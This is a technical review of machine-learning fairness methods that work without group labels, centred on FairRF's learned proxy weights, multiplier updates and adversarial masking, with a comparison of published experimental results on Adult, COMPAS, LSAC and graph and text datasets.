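When the proxies are uncorrelated with each other, the coefficients are proportional to the correlations. Otherwise the two can be very different. Suppose the COMPAS risk score and its text version are exact duplicates, each with a correlation of 0.27 with race, and "Duration" has a correlation of 0.30 with race and is uncorrelated with both. Weights proportional to correlation put 64% of the penalty on the two duplicates together, compared with 47% when the coefficients are used as weights.

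### Weights and masking rates from measured correlations

A developer who has group labels for a sample of people can measure each feature's correlation with the group directly and set the weights in proportion. Zhao and colleagues list the correlations with sex for four features in the Adult dataset. Proportional weights would be 0.70 for relationship status, 0.17 for type of employer, 0.07 for education and 0.06 for age, whereas the weights FairRF learned favoured age.

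Weak correlations are hard to estimate from small samples. Among 400 labelled people, a feature with no link to sex typically shows a correlation of about 0.04 by chance. Twenty such features would together receive about half the total weight, so a developer with a long list of features should set small correlations to zero before calculating the weights.

*Fairness-Aware Node Representation Learning* (Köse and Shen, 2021) uses correlations to decide how often to mask each feature (set it to zero). The method is for graph neural networks, which make predictions about people in a network by combining each person's features with those of their neighbours. Training creates two copies of the data and masks some features in each. The model learns to describe each person in a way that is recognisable across the copies, which discourages it from relying on features that are often masked.

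The masking rate depends on the p-value of a feature's correlation with $S$, which is the probability of seeing a correlation at least that large if the two were unrelated. For a feature with p-value $v_j$ and a base masking rate $f$, the probability of keeping the feature is

$$v_j(1-f)$$

A feature that is clearly linked to $S$ has a p-value near zero, so it is almost always masked. Köse and Shen prove that masking this way leaves less total correlation with $S$ on average than masking all features equally often, if the average amount of masking is the same.

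But a p-value measures how certain a link is, and in a large data set even a very weak link is certain. Among the 22,611 training records from Adult, age's correlation of 0.05 has a p-value far below one in a billion, so the method would mask age almost always, as it would relationship status. It would also mask unrelated features too often. Their p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so with a base rate of 0.2 the method would keep them only 40% of the time on average. Masking rates based on the size of the correlation would avoid both problems.

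The developer also has to measure the correlations at the right point in the model. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Mitigating Sensitive Attribute Leakage*, found that combining features across neighbours can change a feature's correlation with $S$, because people often have neighbours from their own group. In data on 1,000 German bank clients, with gender as the sensitive attribute, deleting the four inputs most correlated with gender (including gender itself) reduced the gap in approval rates from 35.2 to 11.4 percentage points. When they instead ranked the inputs by their correlations after the combining step, the gap fell to 8.3 points.

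On a second data set, of 30,000 credit-card clients, the same deletions reduced the gap between age groups only from 12.9 to 12.0 points, whichever ranking was used. Other inputs can also take over the role of a deleted or masked feature, a weakness that the covariance penalty avoids.

### The maximising update

Without group labels, a developer can still reverse the direction of FairRF's update, so that weight moves towards the proxies the predictions follow most closely. The usual way is to set a tolerance $\epsilon_j$ for each proxy, the largest penalty the developer will accept, and to minimise the classification loss subject to $R_j \le \epsilon_j$. Each limit gets a Lagrange multiplier, a number that sets how strongly training enforces it:

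$$\lambda_j \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda_j + \gamma\,(R_j-\epsilon_j)\big)$$

The step size $\gamma$ controls how fast the multipliers change. Training has five steps:

1. Train the model on the classification loss and set every multiplier to zero.
2. Take several gradient steps on $\mathcal{L}_{cls}+\sum_j\lambda_j R_j$.
3. Measure each $R_j$ on the whole training set.
4. Update the multipliers.
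5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the penalties settle at or below their tolerances.

These multipliers replace both the feature weights and the penalty strength $\eta$, because they don't sum to one and each keeps growing until its proxy meets the tolerance. With standardised features, a tolerance is also easier to interpret than $\eta$. If the predictions have a standard deviation of 0.3, a tolerance of 0.015 allows a correlation of up to 0.05.

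The tolerance $\epsilon_j$ must be above zero. $R_j$ is an absolute value, so with a tolerance of zero, $R_j-\epsilon_j$ would never be negative. The multiplier could then never fall, and chance covariances would keep raising it. A developer who wants exactly zero covariance can drop the absolute value and let the multiplier take either sign, adding $\gamma$ times the signed covariance in each round. This also removes the abrupt reversal near zero that makes FairRF's gradient steps overshoot.

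*FairGBM* (Cruz, Belém et al., 2022) uses this kind of update to train gradient-boosted decision trees, which are popular for financial data. Its limits apply to labelled groups, but one part of its design would also help with proxies. Only the model step needs a smooth measure of unfairness, so *FairGBM* trains the model on a smooth substitute for the error rates and updates the multipliers with the actual rates. With proxies, the developer could train the model on the covariance between a feature and the scores, but raise the multiplier according to the covariance between the feature and the final yes-or-no decisions. The model could then no longer satisfy the limit just by moving all its scores closer together.

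Some training procedures don't accept an added penalty. *OmniFair* (Zhang, Chu and colleagues, 2021) instead converts the multipliers into weights on the training examples, which most standard software accepts. It retrains the classifier for each setting of the multipliers and searches for the most accurate model that meets every limit. With several limits, it searches by hill climbing, repeatedly making small changes that bring the model closer to the goal. This method also uses labelled groups, and Zhang and colleagues caution that the chosen model may violate the limits on new data.

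### The maximising rule with weights that sum to one

The maximising update also has a version with a fixed total weight, which makes it directly comparable with FairRF. For a fixed model, the developer chooses the weights that maximise

$$\sum_j\lambda_j R_j-\beta\sum_j\lambda_j^2$$

under the same constraints as before. The derivation is the same as for FairRF with the signs reversed:

$$\lambda_j=\max\Big(0,\ \frac{R_j-c}{2\beta}\Big)$$

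The cut-off $c$ is the value that makes the weights sum to one. Features with a penalty below $c$ get no weight. For penalties of 0.02, 0.10 and 0.30 and $\beta=0.5$, all three features get some weight and $c$ is $(0.42-1)/3=-0.193$. The first weight is $(0.02+0.193)/1=0.21$.

| Penalty | Minimising, $\beta=0.5$ | Maximising, $\beta=0.5$ | Minimising, $\beta=0.1$ | Maximising, $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
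| 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0 | 1 |

The maximising rule replaces the soft minimum of the penalties with a soft maximum, so a model no longer scores well if some proxies have high penalties. At $\beta=0.1$, FairRF's objective ranks a model with penalties of 0, 0.30 and 0.30 above one with penalties of 0.10 for all three. The soft maximum is about 0.28 for the first model and 0.10 for the second, so the maximising rule ranks the second higher.

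The new objective is also easier to minimise. For a linear score, each $R_j$ is convex in the model's parameters, and so is their soft maximum. If the loss is also convex, every starting point leads to the same lowest value. FairRF's objective has no such guarantee even for a linear score, and neither objective has one for a neural network.

The maximising rule would at first have favoured relationship status on Adult and the risk score on COMPAS, the two features to which FairRF gave zero weight.

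The drawback is that a mistake in the candidate set can lower accuracy without narrowing the gap between the groups. Suppose the lender lists a feature that is unrelated to group but splits applicants into two equal halves, with repayment rates of 70% and 40%. A model that uses only this feature is right about 65% of applicants. Forcing the covariance to zero gives everyone a score of 0.55, so the model approves everyone and is right about 55% of them. The gap between the groups is zero in both cases.

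FairRF largely avoids this mistake because it gives little weight to features with large penalties. The maximising rule is therefore better when the list is short and the developer has good evidence for every proxy. The developer can also use tolerances to express partial confidence, for example by setting 0.01 for a proxy with a well-documented link to $S$ and 0.10 for a doubtful one.

### Oscillation and damping

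Under the maximising rule, a proxy that gains weight gets a smaller penalty and then loses weight. This usually keeps the weights balanced, but they swing back and forth if the correction is too large.

In the earlier example, two proxies each have a penalty of 0.20 at zero weight, which falls by 0.01 for every tenth of the total weight the proxy receives. If one proxy starts with a weight of 0.55 and $\beta=0.5$, its weight moves to 0.495 and then to 0.5005. With $\beta=0.02$, its weight moves from 0.55 to 0.375, then 0.81, then 0, and then alternates between 1 and 0 forever. The minimising rule at the same $\beta$ gives one proxy all the weight and keeps it there. Moving only halfway to the new weights in each round prevents the endless alternation, because each swing is then a quarter smaller than the last.

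Lagrange multipliers oscillate for a related reason, explained in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues, 2024). A multiplier is the running total of all past violations of its limit. If the penalty has been above the tolerance for many rounds, the multiplier is large, and it stays large for some time after the penalty falls below the tolerance. During that time, training reduces the penalty further than the developer asked and sacrifices accuracy. The multiplier then shrinks too far, and the penalty rises again.

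Their remedy borrows from proportional-integral (PI) controllers, the feedback rule in many cruise-control systems. With $e_t=R_j-\epsilon_j$ for the excess in round $t$, the update becomes

$$\lambda_j\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda_j+\gamma\,e_t+\kappa\,(e_t-e_{t-1})\big)$$

The new term is negative while the penalty is falling, so the multiplier slows down before the penalty reaches the tolerance. In this example, the tolerance is 0.05 and both $\gamma$ and $\kappa$ are 1:

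| Round | Penalty | Excess | Change in multiplier, ordinary update | Change in multiplier, PI update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.15 | +0.15 | +0.05 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.07 | +0.07 | −0.01 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.02 | +0.02 | −0.03 |

By the third round the PI update is already lowering the multiplier, although the penalty is still more than twice the tolerance.

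Momentum, a standard way to speed up gradient descent, tends to worsen the oscillation. Sohrabi and colleagues prove that the common forms of momentum are special cases of their rule. With ordinary positive momentum, $\kappa$ is negative, so the multiplier grows faster when the penalty is already improving. Resetting a multiplier to zero once its limit holds prevents the overshoot, but a noisy measurement can trigger the reset by accident.

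Sohrabi and colleagues tested their PI update on the Adult dataset, with labels for ten groups defined by race and gender. They required each group's rate of positive predictions to equal the overall rate, and updated the multipliers once per pass through the data, using exact measurements on the whole training set. Without constraints, the largest violation was 20 percentage points. The ordinary update and the PI update both reduced it to about 1.7 points, but the PI update was faster and gave higher accuracy on the training data (92.4% versus 89%).

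To achieve this, they had to replace $e_t$ in the new term with a heavily smoothed average of recent values, because the unsmoothed term amplified measurement noise and made the multipliers unstable. So the ordinary update is a reasonable first choice for a fairness penalty, and damping is worth adding if the recorded multipliers swing. To tune the damping, Sohrabi and colleagues recommend starting with a large $\kappa$ and then trying several values of $\gamma$ around a step size that suits the ordinary update.

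### Masks learned against an adversary

If the developer has group labels for the training data, a second model can learn which features reveal $S$, including features that do so only in combination. Wang, Zhao and colleagues developed a method of this kind, FairVGNN, for graph neural networks. It has four trainable parts:

- a mask generator, which holds a learnable probability of keeping each feature
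- an encoder, which turns the masked features and the network of neighbours into a short description of each person
- a classifier, which predicts the label from that description
- a discriminator, which predicts $S$ from the same description

Training alternates between the discriminator and the generator. The discriminator learns to predict $S$. The generator then adjusts the keeping probabilities to push the discriminator's output towards 0.5, which is no better than a guess. Another term in the generator's loss penalises masking, since otherwise the generator could succeed by masking everything.

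The mask probabilities also limit the model's weights. If the masks keep feature $j$ a fraction $p_j$ of the time, FairVGNN limits every first-layer weight on that feature to an absolute value of at most $\theta p_j$, where $\theta$ is a threshold the developer chooses. With $\theta=0.1$, a feature that the masks keep 90% of the time can have weights up to 0.09, and one that they keep 20% of the time only up to 0.02. This limit is a safeguard in case the adversarial training, which is often unstable, leaves some information about $S$ in the description.

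On the German data, with one type of network (GIN), FairVGNN cut the gap in approval rates from 13.6 percentage points to 0.4, probably by approving nearly everyone. About 70% of the clients in these data are good risks, so a model that approves everyone would have no gap, an accuracy of about 70% and an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 82.4%. FairVGNN's accuracy was 70.2% and its F1 score was 82.4%. The scores it gave clients still ranked them almost as well as the ordinary network's did, so a stricter cut-off might bring much of the gap back.

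The results on 18,876 bail records, with race as the sensitive attribute, are more informative because the model's accuracy there was well above what a constant prediction would achieve. Wang, Zhao and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. The gaps are in percentage points:

| Version | GIN network | GraphSAGE network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 8.6 | 2.2 |
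| FairVGNN without masks or mask-based limits | 7.5 | 3.5 |
| Fixed weight limits, no masks | 6.8 | 1.5 |
| Masks, no weight limits | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| Complete method | 5.7 | 1.1 |

The masks produced most of the effect in the GIN network, and the weight limits produced most of it in the GraphSAGE network. Many of the differences are no larger than the variation between repeated runs, which has a standard deviation of up to 1.6 points.

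FairVGNN's discriminator is a single linear layer, so it can detect only linear traces of $S$ in the description. A stronger discriminator would find more, but could make training less stable. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2024) argue more generally in *Fair Graph Representation Learning via Sensitive Attribute Disentanglement* that removing everything linked to $S$ also removes information the task needs. Their method, FairSAD, first trains the network to collect the information about $S$ in one part of its internal description, then learns a mask for the description instead of the inputs.

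The imaginary lender doesn't have the group labels that all of this requires. If it did, it could more simply penalise the covariance with $S$ directly. An adversary is worth the extra complexity when the covariance misses a relationship, such as a non-linear one, or when the developer wants to know which inputs reveal the group.

### Estimating the hidden attribute from all the proxies

A developer does not need separate feature weights if they merge the proxies into one estimate of $S$ and penalise the covariance between that estimate and the predictions. *Learning fair models without sensitive attributes* (Zhu, Dai and colleagues, 2023) does this without any group labels. Its method, FairWS, comes from the same group at Pennsylvania State University as FairRF.

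It assumes that two hidden quantities lie behind each person's record. One, $a$, represents the sensitive attribute, and the other, $z$, represents everything else. The proxies and the label depend on both, while the remaining features depend only on $z$. FairWS fits this model with a variational autoencoder, a set of neural networks that compress each record into a few numbers and learn to reconstruct the record from them:

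1. One encoder calculates $a$ from the proxies and the label. Another calculates $z$ from all the features and the label.
2. Decoders reconstruct the proxies and the label from $a$ and $z$ together, and the remaining features from $z$ alone.
3. An optional term in the loss discourages any statistical link between $a$ and $z$.
4. After this training, the developer calculates $a$ for everyone and trains the classifier with a penalty on the covariance between the predictions and each number in $a$.

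(One equation in the paper gives the remaining features as the input for $a$ instead of the proxies. This looks like a misprint, because the description of the networks uses the proxies.)

The main advantage over FairRF is that the proxies can be text or a social network. Covariance with a browsing history has no obvious meaning, but a neural network can compress the history into numbers for which covariance is meaningful. Zhu and colleagues give the example of inferring gender from the products a person looks at online. On ordinary tabular data such as Adult, they report slightly smaller fairness gaps than FairRF's.

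However, as with FairRF's weights, nothing in the training connects $a$ with the attribute the developer cares about. FairWS receives no information about $S$ except the choice of proxies. On Adult, it uses the same three proxies as FairRF. Their most obvious common factor is whether a person is married, so the autoencoder may well learn that instead of sex.

Using the label to calculate $a$ creates a second difficulty. If $a$ partly reflects the label, the penalty discourages the classifier from predicting the label accurately. The weighting problem can also recur, because $a$ may consist of several numbers and the penalty treats them all equally, even any that are unrelated to $S$.

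*Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) calculates how much unfairness can remain when a model is fair to estimated groups. Suppose the estimated groups have the same sizes as the true ones, and the estimate is wrong for a fraction $q$ of each group. If the approval rates are equal across the estimated groups, each true group's rate can differ from the overall rate by at most $q$. With two equally large groups, the gap between them can reach $2q$. The lender's district is wrong for 20% of each group, so the largest possible gap is 40 percentage points. The earlier example, in which decisions were uncorrelated with district but the approval rates were 40% and zero, has this gap.

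Without group labels, a developer using FairWS can't estimate $q$. A small separate data set with both the true and the estimated group would be enough to do so, even without the other features or the repayment label. Wang, Guo and colleagues use such information to train models that stay fair under every assignment of true groups consistent with the known error rates. This lowers accuracy if the error rates are high, because the model must then be fair under many assignments other than the real one.

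### Weighting people instead of features

Several well-known methods also learn weights during training, but they weight people rather than features, so the weights don't show which proxies matter. *FairGrad* (Maheshwari and Perrot, 2022) uses group labels and multipliers to give more weight to the errors of disadvantaged groups and less to those of advantaged ones, with negative weights where necessary. Adversarial reweighted learning (ARL) needs no group labels. A second model searches for kinds of people for whom the classifier makes many errors, and training gives them more weight. *Towards Harmless Rawlsian Fairness Regardless of Demographic Prior* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) also works without group labels, giving more weight to anyone whose loss is above average to make everyone's loss similar. It reports that this improved fairness in predicting quantities but usually not in classification.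 ARL and this last method are designed to make the model work equally well for everyone, which differs from demographic parity. A perfect predictor would meet that goal completely but still leave the imaginary lender with a demographic parity gap.

### The rules side by side

| Rule | Information needed | Direction of the update | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | A list of proxies | None | Irrelevant features dilute the penalty on strong proxies |
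| Expert-set weights | Domain knowledge or published statistics | None | The figures may not fit the actual applicants |
| Weights from correlations | Group labels for a sample | None, or towards features linked to $S$ | Overlapping proxies count twice, and small samples add noise |
| FairRF | A list of proxies | Towards the smallest penalties | Strong proxies may get no weight |
| Lagrange multipliers | A list of proxies and a tolerance for each | Towards penalties above their tolerance | An irrelevant but predictive feature costs accuracy, and multipliers can oscillate |
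| FairVGNN | Group labels for the training data | Towards hiding features that reveal $S$ | Unstable training, and a weak discriminator misses some links |
| FairWS | A list of proxies, which may include text or networks | No feature weights | The estimate may represent something other than $S$ |

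## What the published experiments show

Zhao and colleagues tested FairRF on Adult, COMPAS and LSAC, using the small neural network, the proxy lists and the 5:2:3 data split described earlier. They ran each experiment five times and averaged the results. They compared FairRF with five other models:

- the plain network, with no fairness penalty
- the same network with the covariance penalty applied to the true sensitive attribute, which requires group labels
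- the plain network without the listed proxies among its inputs
- ARL, the reweighting method mentioned earlier
- KSMOTE, which sorts the records into clusters and treats the clusters as if they were the groups

Each cell below gives the accuracy, the equal opportunity gap and the demographic parity gap, in that order.

| Model | Adult | COMPAS | LSAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.856 / 0.046 / 0.089 | 0.681 / 0.242 / 0.171 | 0.805 / 0.042 / 0.016 |
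| Penalty with group labels | 0.845 / 0.040 / 0.058 | 0.674 / 0.154 / 0.122 | 0.801 / 0.014 / 0.004 |
| Proxies deleted | 0.801 / 0.124 / 0.071 | 0.595 / 0.205 / 0.185 | 0.763 / 0.037 / 0.015 |
| ARL | 0.861 / 0.034 / 0.141 | 0.672 / 0.197 / 0.286 | 0.811 / 0.029 / 0.022 |
| KSMOTE | 0.560 / 0.141 / 0.120 | 0.601 / 0.203 / 0.151 | 0.722 / 0.028 / 0.012 |
| FairRF | 0.832 / 0.025 / 0.066 | 0.661 / 0.166 / 0.143 | 0.796 / 0.023 / 0.007 |

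FairRF reduced both gaps on all three data sets. On Adult, the equal opportunity gap fell by 46%, the parity gap fell by 26%, and accuracy fell by 2.4 percentage points. FairRF did better than deleting the proxies on all nine results. The parity gap fell least on COMPAS, by 16%. Part of the reason may be the penalty strength for COMPAS, which the conference version of the paper gives as 0.15, not 0.3.

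Reducing the parity gap lowered accuracy much less when the model was trained with group labels. For each point taken off the gap, FairRF, which doesn't use group labels, lost about one point of accuracy on Adult and LSAC and 0.7 points on COMPAS. The model with labels lost between 0.1 and 0.4 points. Its results come from one penalty strength, and a stronger penalty would have given a smaller parity gap and lower accuracy, so it isn't really the upper bound on FairRF's performance that Zhao and colleagues treat it as. On Adult, FairRF has the smaller equal opportunity gap of the two.

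Adversarially reweighted learning (ARL) reduced the equal opportunity gap in every case but increased the parity gap, which it was not designed to reduce. In *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (2020), ARL raised the AUC for the smallest group in Adult from 0.875 to 0.942. KSMOTE was a weak baseline, with an accuracy of 0.560 on Adult, where predicting a low income for everyone would be right about 75% of the time.

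The improvements on Adult are large compared with the variation between runs. On COMPAS the parity gap fell by 0.028, with a standard error of about 0.012, so that result is less certain. At least one entry in the LSAC results can't be right as printed. KSMOTE's parity gap there has an average of 0.012 and a standard deviation of 0.041, but five non-negative numbers with that average can have a standard deviation of at most 0.027.

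### What learning the weights adds

Zhao and colleagues also trained several variants of FairRF. One keeps the weights equal throughout training. The others learn the weights but change the candidate set.

| Version | Adult | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| FairRF | 0.832 / 0.025 / 0.066 | 0.661 / 0.166 / 0.143 |
| Fixed equal weights | 0.822 / 0.065 / 0.057 | 0.631 / 0.256 / 0.159 |
| Best single proxy | 0.830 / 0.029 / 0.067 | 0.648 / 0.183 / 0.164 |
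| One proxy swapped for an unrelated feature | 0.834 / 0.030 / 0.068 | 0.653 / 0.219 / 0.154 |
| All input features | 0.835 / 0.035 / 0.068 | 0.651 / 0.235 / 0.168 |
| Random features | 0.830 / 0.041 / 0.057 | 0.637 / 0.226 / 0.161 |

Only the comparison with the equal-weights version isolates the effect of learning the weights, because that version uses the same proxies as FairRF. FairRF did better on every measure except the parity gap on Adult. The Adult result may be partly due to the learned weights making the penalty weaker. Testing this would require training both versions at many penalty strengths and comparing them at equal accuracy, but Zhao and colleagues published only one setting for each.

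With equal weights, the equal opportunity gap on Adult was 0.065, compared with 0.046 for the plain network. Pushing hard for parity is known to carry this risk. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) tested a method that removes group information from a model's internal description of each person. On Adult, the parity gap fell from about 0.4 to 0.04–0.05, while the equal opportunity gap rose from 0.27–0.30 to 0.37–0.43. One possible cause is that the penalty overshoots. If it lowers men's scores enough to bring the overall averages together, high-earning men may end up with lower scores than high-earning women. The published gaps are absolute values, so they wouldn't show that the gap had reversed.

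Zhu and colleagues, who developed FairWS, also tested equal weights on Adult. They penalised the same three proxies and got an accuracy of 0.832, an equal opportunity gap of 0.061 and a parity gap of 0.088. The equal opportunity gap is again larger than the plain network's. But the parity gap is almost the same as the plain network's 0.089, whereas Zhao and colleagues had reduced it to 0.057 with equal weights. Learned weights therefore have an advantage for equal opportunity on Adult in both papers, but a disadvantage for parity in only one.

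The choice of proxies hardly mattered on Adult. The best single proxy did about as well as three proxies with learned weights, but Zhao and colleagues found it by trying all the candidates, which a developer without group labels couldn't do. Swapping one proxy for an unrelated feature also made no clear difference. On COMPAS the choice mattered more. Penalising all the input features lowered accuracy by three points and barely changed either gap. Zhao and colleagues conclude that FairRF works with little domain knowledge, but their COMPAS results only weakly support that.

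The strangest result is that three features picked at random gave a smaller parity gap on Adult than the three that Zhao and colleagues had chosen as proxies for sex. Some random sets will have contained good proxies by luck. If they were drawn from the 12 features that Zhu and colleagues count in Adult, 62% of the sets would include at least one of the chosen three. That might explain why random features did as well as the chosen ones, but not why they did better. Zhu and colleagues saw something similar with FairWS, where the parity gap was 0.057 with random features and 0.054 with the chosen ones.

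Much of the improvement on Adult may have little to do with proxies for sex. A covariance penalty on almost any useful feature can shrink the gap in average scores just by making the predictions less confident. Lower confidence can't be the only effect, because accuracy also fell, so some decisions must have changed. Zhao and colleagues don't report the gap in decisions, which would help show how much of the improvement came from lower confidence.

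### Other classifiers

Zhao and colleagues repeated the main test with two simpler classifiers. One was a linear model, which they call linear regression, and the other was a support vector machine (SVM), which looks for the boundary that best separates the two classes.

| Classifier | Adult | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, plain | 0.832 / 0.053 / 0.125 | 0.678 / 0.215 / 0.198 |
| Linear, FairRF | 0.815 / 0.022 / 0.072 | 0.671 / 0.201 / 0.146 |
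| SVM, plain | 0.775 / 0.083 / 0.117 | 0.664 / 0.241 / 0.151 |
| SVM, FairRF | 0.775 / 0.031 / 0.056 | 0.661 / 0.162 / 0.134 |

The gaps shrank in every case, and on Adult they shrank more than they had for the neural network. Only the drop in the linear model's equal opportunity gap on COMPAS is too small to trust. It was 0.014, while the plain model's results varied by 0.033 between runs.

On Adult, the penalty makes the SVM fairer without changing its accuracy of 0.775, but that accuracy is only slightly better than predicting a low income for everyone, so the plain SVM had little accuracy to lose. The neural network with FairRF has the same accuracy as the plain linear model, 0.832, and its gaps are about half as large. On these figures, a developer willing to accept the accuracy of a linear model would do better to train a network with the penalty.

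### Graphs and text

Zhu and colleagues provide new evidence from two data sets whose proxies aren't ordinary columns, on which they compared FairRF with their own method, FairWS. They had an interest in promoting FairWS, although two of the four, Dai and Wang, had also worked on FairRF. They probably copied their FairRF results on a third data set, Adult, from the published ones, since the two sets of results are identical despite a different data split and three runs instead of five.

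The Credit Defaulter data set has 30,000 people, who are linked if their purchase and payment records are similar. The task is to predict whether someone is married, the sensitive attribute is age, and the links serve as the proxy. The Animate data set has 12,772 users of an anime website, with their written reviews as the proxy. The task is to predict whether a user's favourite titles rank in the top 400, and the sensitive attribute is whether the user gives those favourites an average score above 8. People don't need protection on the basis of how they score anime, so Animate tests the technique but doesn't represent a real fairness problem.

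To give FairRF usable proxies, Zhu and colleagues converted each person's links or reviews into a list of numbers, called an embedding.

| Model | Credit Defaulter | Animate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.731 / 0.159 / 0.101 | 0.755 / 0.330 / 0.391 |
| Penalty with group labels | 0.713 / 0.137 / 0.087 | 0.738 / 0.202 / 0.264 |
| Proxies deleted | 0.674 / 0.148 / 0.092 | 0.715 / 0.193 / 0.273 |
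| Penalty without learned weights | 0.668 / 0.121 / 0.089 | 0.726 / 0.257 / 0.329 |
| FairRF | 0.682 / 0.163 / 0.106 | 0.715 / 0.225 / 0.291 |
| FairWS | 0.720 / 0.145 / 0.087 | 0.726 / 0.173 / 0.247 |

On Credit Defaulter, FairRF lost almost five points of accuracy and left both gaps slightly larger than the plain network's. Penalising the same embedding entries without learned weights reduced both gaps, so the learned weights, rather than the embedding, seem to cause the failure. An embedding usually has many entries, some nearly unrelated to the predictions, and the minimising update moves weight towards those.

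On Animate, however, FairRF reduced both gaps by roughly a quarter to a third, more than the penalty without learned weights did. Zhu and colleagues write that FairRF "cannot work" on graph and text data, but this overstates its failure on text. Still, deleting the reviews gave the same accuracy as FairRF and smaller gaps, so there was no reason to use FairRF on Animate either.

### Re-runs by other groups

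Two later papers reran FairRF on Adult and COMPAS. *Fairness Under Demographic Scarce Regime* (2023) used the code and settings that Zhao and colleagues recommend, but with logistic regression, and averaged seven runs. *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (Lin and Booth, 2026) followed the original set-up more closely, with five random splits. The arrows run from the plain model to FairRF.

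| Experiment | Accuracy | Equal opportunity gap | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: Zhao and colleagues | 0.856 → 0.832 | 0.046 → 0.025 | 0.089 → 0.066 |
| Adult: *Fairness Under Demographic Scarce Regime* | 0.851 → 0.838 | 0.088 → 0.063 | 0.171 → 0.162 |
| Adult: Lin and Booth | 0.856 → 0.846 | 0.046 → 0.041 | 0.089 → 0.075 |
| COMPAS: Zhao and colleagues | 0.681 → 0.661 | 0.242 → 0.166 | 0.171 → 0.143 |
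| COMPAS: *Fairness Under Demographic Scarce Regime* | 0.681 → 0.669 | 0.325 → 0.319 | 0.285 → 0.289 |
| COMPAS: Lin and Booth | 0.681 → 0.676 | 0.242 → 0.130 | 0.171 → 0.135 |

In the 2023 re-run, FairRF barely improved parity. The drop in disparity on Adult could be due to chance, and neither gap changed noticeably on COMPAS, while accuracy fell by about a point on both datasets. One explanation is that settings tuned for a neural network don't suit a logistic regression, especially since the penalty's strength depends on how the developer scales the features. Another is that the 2023 figures probably measure gaps in decisions, not in average scores. If FairRF works partly by making predictions less confident, the gap in decisions would shrink less than the gap in average scores. Nobody has tested which explanation is right.

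The same paper shows how much a few group labels can help. The researchers trained a model on the labelled fifth of the data to predict the sensitive attribute, used its predictions to fill in the rest, and trained a classifier to be fair to the predicted groups. On Adult, this gave a parity gap of 0.009 and an accuracy of 0.829, compared with 0.162 and 0.838 for FairRF. The method also used a different algorithm to enforce fairness, so the smaller gap is not due to the labels alone. KSMOTE reached an accuracy of 0.814 on Adult in this paper, compared with 0.560 in the original comparison.

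Lin and Booth broadly confirm the original results. On Adult they found smaller improvements and a smaller loss of accuracy, which looks like the effect of a milder penalty. On COMPAS they found larger improvements than Zhao and colleagues had. But they copied their figures for the plain model from the original results, so the arrows in their rows compare models from different experiments. They also use a stricter "equal opportunity" gap. They measure the difference between the groups in the rate of positive predictions, first among people with positive labels and then among people with negative labels, and report the larger difference. This makes the COMPAS result more impressive and may partly explain the smaller improvements on Adult.

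*Fairness without Demographics through Knowledge Distillation* (Chai, Jang and Wang, 2022) reports another set of results, with race as the sensitive attribute. *Fairness without Sensitive Attributes via Knowledge Sharing* (Ni, Han and colleagues, 2024) reprints them next to the results for its own method. On COMPAS, FairRF had a smaller parity gap than ARL (21.5 percentage points against 25.4), but it had the lowest accuracy and the largest gap in error rates of all the methods.

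On a reconstructed version of Adult that records exact incomes, FairRF had a parity gap of 11.4 points and an accuracy of 83.7%. In a separate test on the same data, Chai and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier, which had a gap of 11.8 points and an accuracy of 85.2%. Replacing the yes-or-no labels with graded ones, based on how far each person's income was from $50,000, reduced the gap to 10.8 points with almost no loss of accuracy. The differences in the gap are within the noise, but FairRF's loss of accuracy is larger than the noise.

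*Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (2025) used FairRF for a different purpose, to choose which feature to alter when searching for inputs that expose unfair behaviour. With gender as the sensitive attribute, the paper's own causal method selected relationship status, while FairRF selected type of employer. FairRF's selection matches the weights that Zhao and colleagues published for Adult, where relationship status had a weight of zero.

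All of these papers propose a competing method, so their researchers had little incentive to tune FairRF carefully. The original paper has the opposite bias, because its researchers were proposing FairRF. The field lacks a comparison by researchers who aren't proposing a method of their own.

### The benchmark data

The parity gaps reported for plain models on Adult differ widely, though they should be similar. Zhao and colleagues report a gap of 0.089 for their plain model. *FFB* (2023), a benchmark for fairness methods, reports a gap of 0.167 between men and women for a classifier with almost the same accuracy. This is close to the 0.171 in the 2023 re-run.

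Measuring average scores instead of decisions doesn't explain the difference. In Adult, about 31% of men and 11% of women earn more than $50,000, so a model whose average score for each sex matched these rates would have a gap of about 0.20. *FFB* also compares the two groups' distributions of scores, and finds a gap of 0.184. The plain network that Zhao and colleagues started from was therefore already unusually fair, for reasons they don't discuss. FairRF's 0.066 may depend on details of their data preparation that another developer wouldn't reproduce.

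LSAC has a different problem in that there is little unfairness to remove. The plain network's parity gap was 0.016. In *Fairness Under Demographic Scarce Regime*, a model trained to predict the sensitive attribute from the other LSAC features was right only 55% of the time, and the classifier's parity gap was 0.014. Data with hardly any proxies is a weak test of a method that relies on them. It is also unclear what the model predicts. Zhao and colleagues describe the label as passing the bar exam and the records as admissions from 2005 to 2007, but the bar exam study they cite dates from 1998. The paper that introduced ARL describes the LSAC task as predicting law school admission.

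COMPAS comes in several versions. Zhao and colleagues used 11,750 records, while Chai and colleagues started with 7,215 and kept the 6,150 that belonged to black or white defendants. Ni and colleagues argue that the dataset's labels reflect the biases of the officials who produced them, and that a classifier learns these biases. When they tested a logistic regression, error rates differed between racial groups by at most 13 points among its least confident predictions and by 35 to 37 points among its most confident ones.

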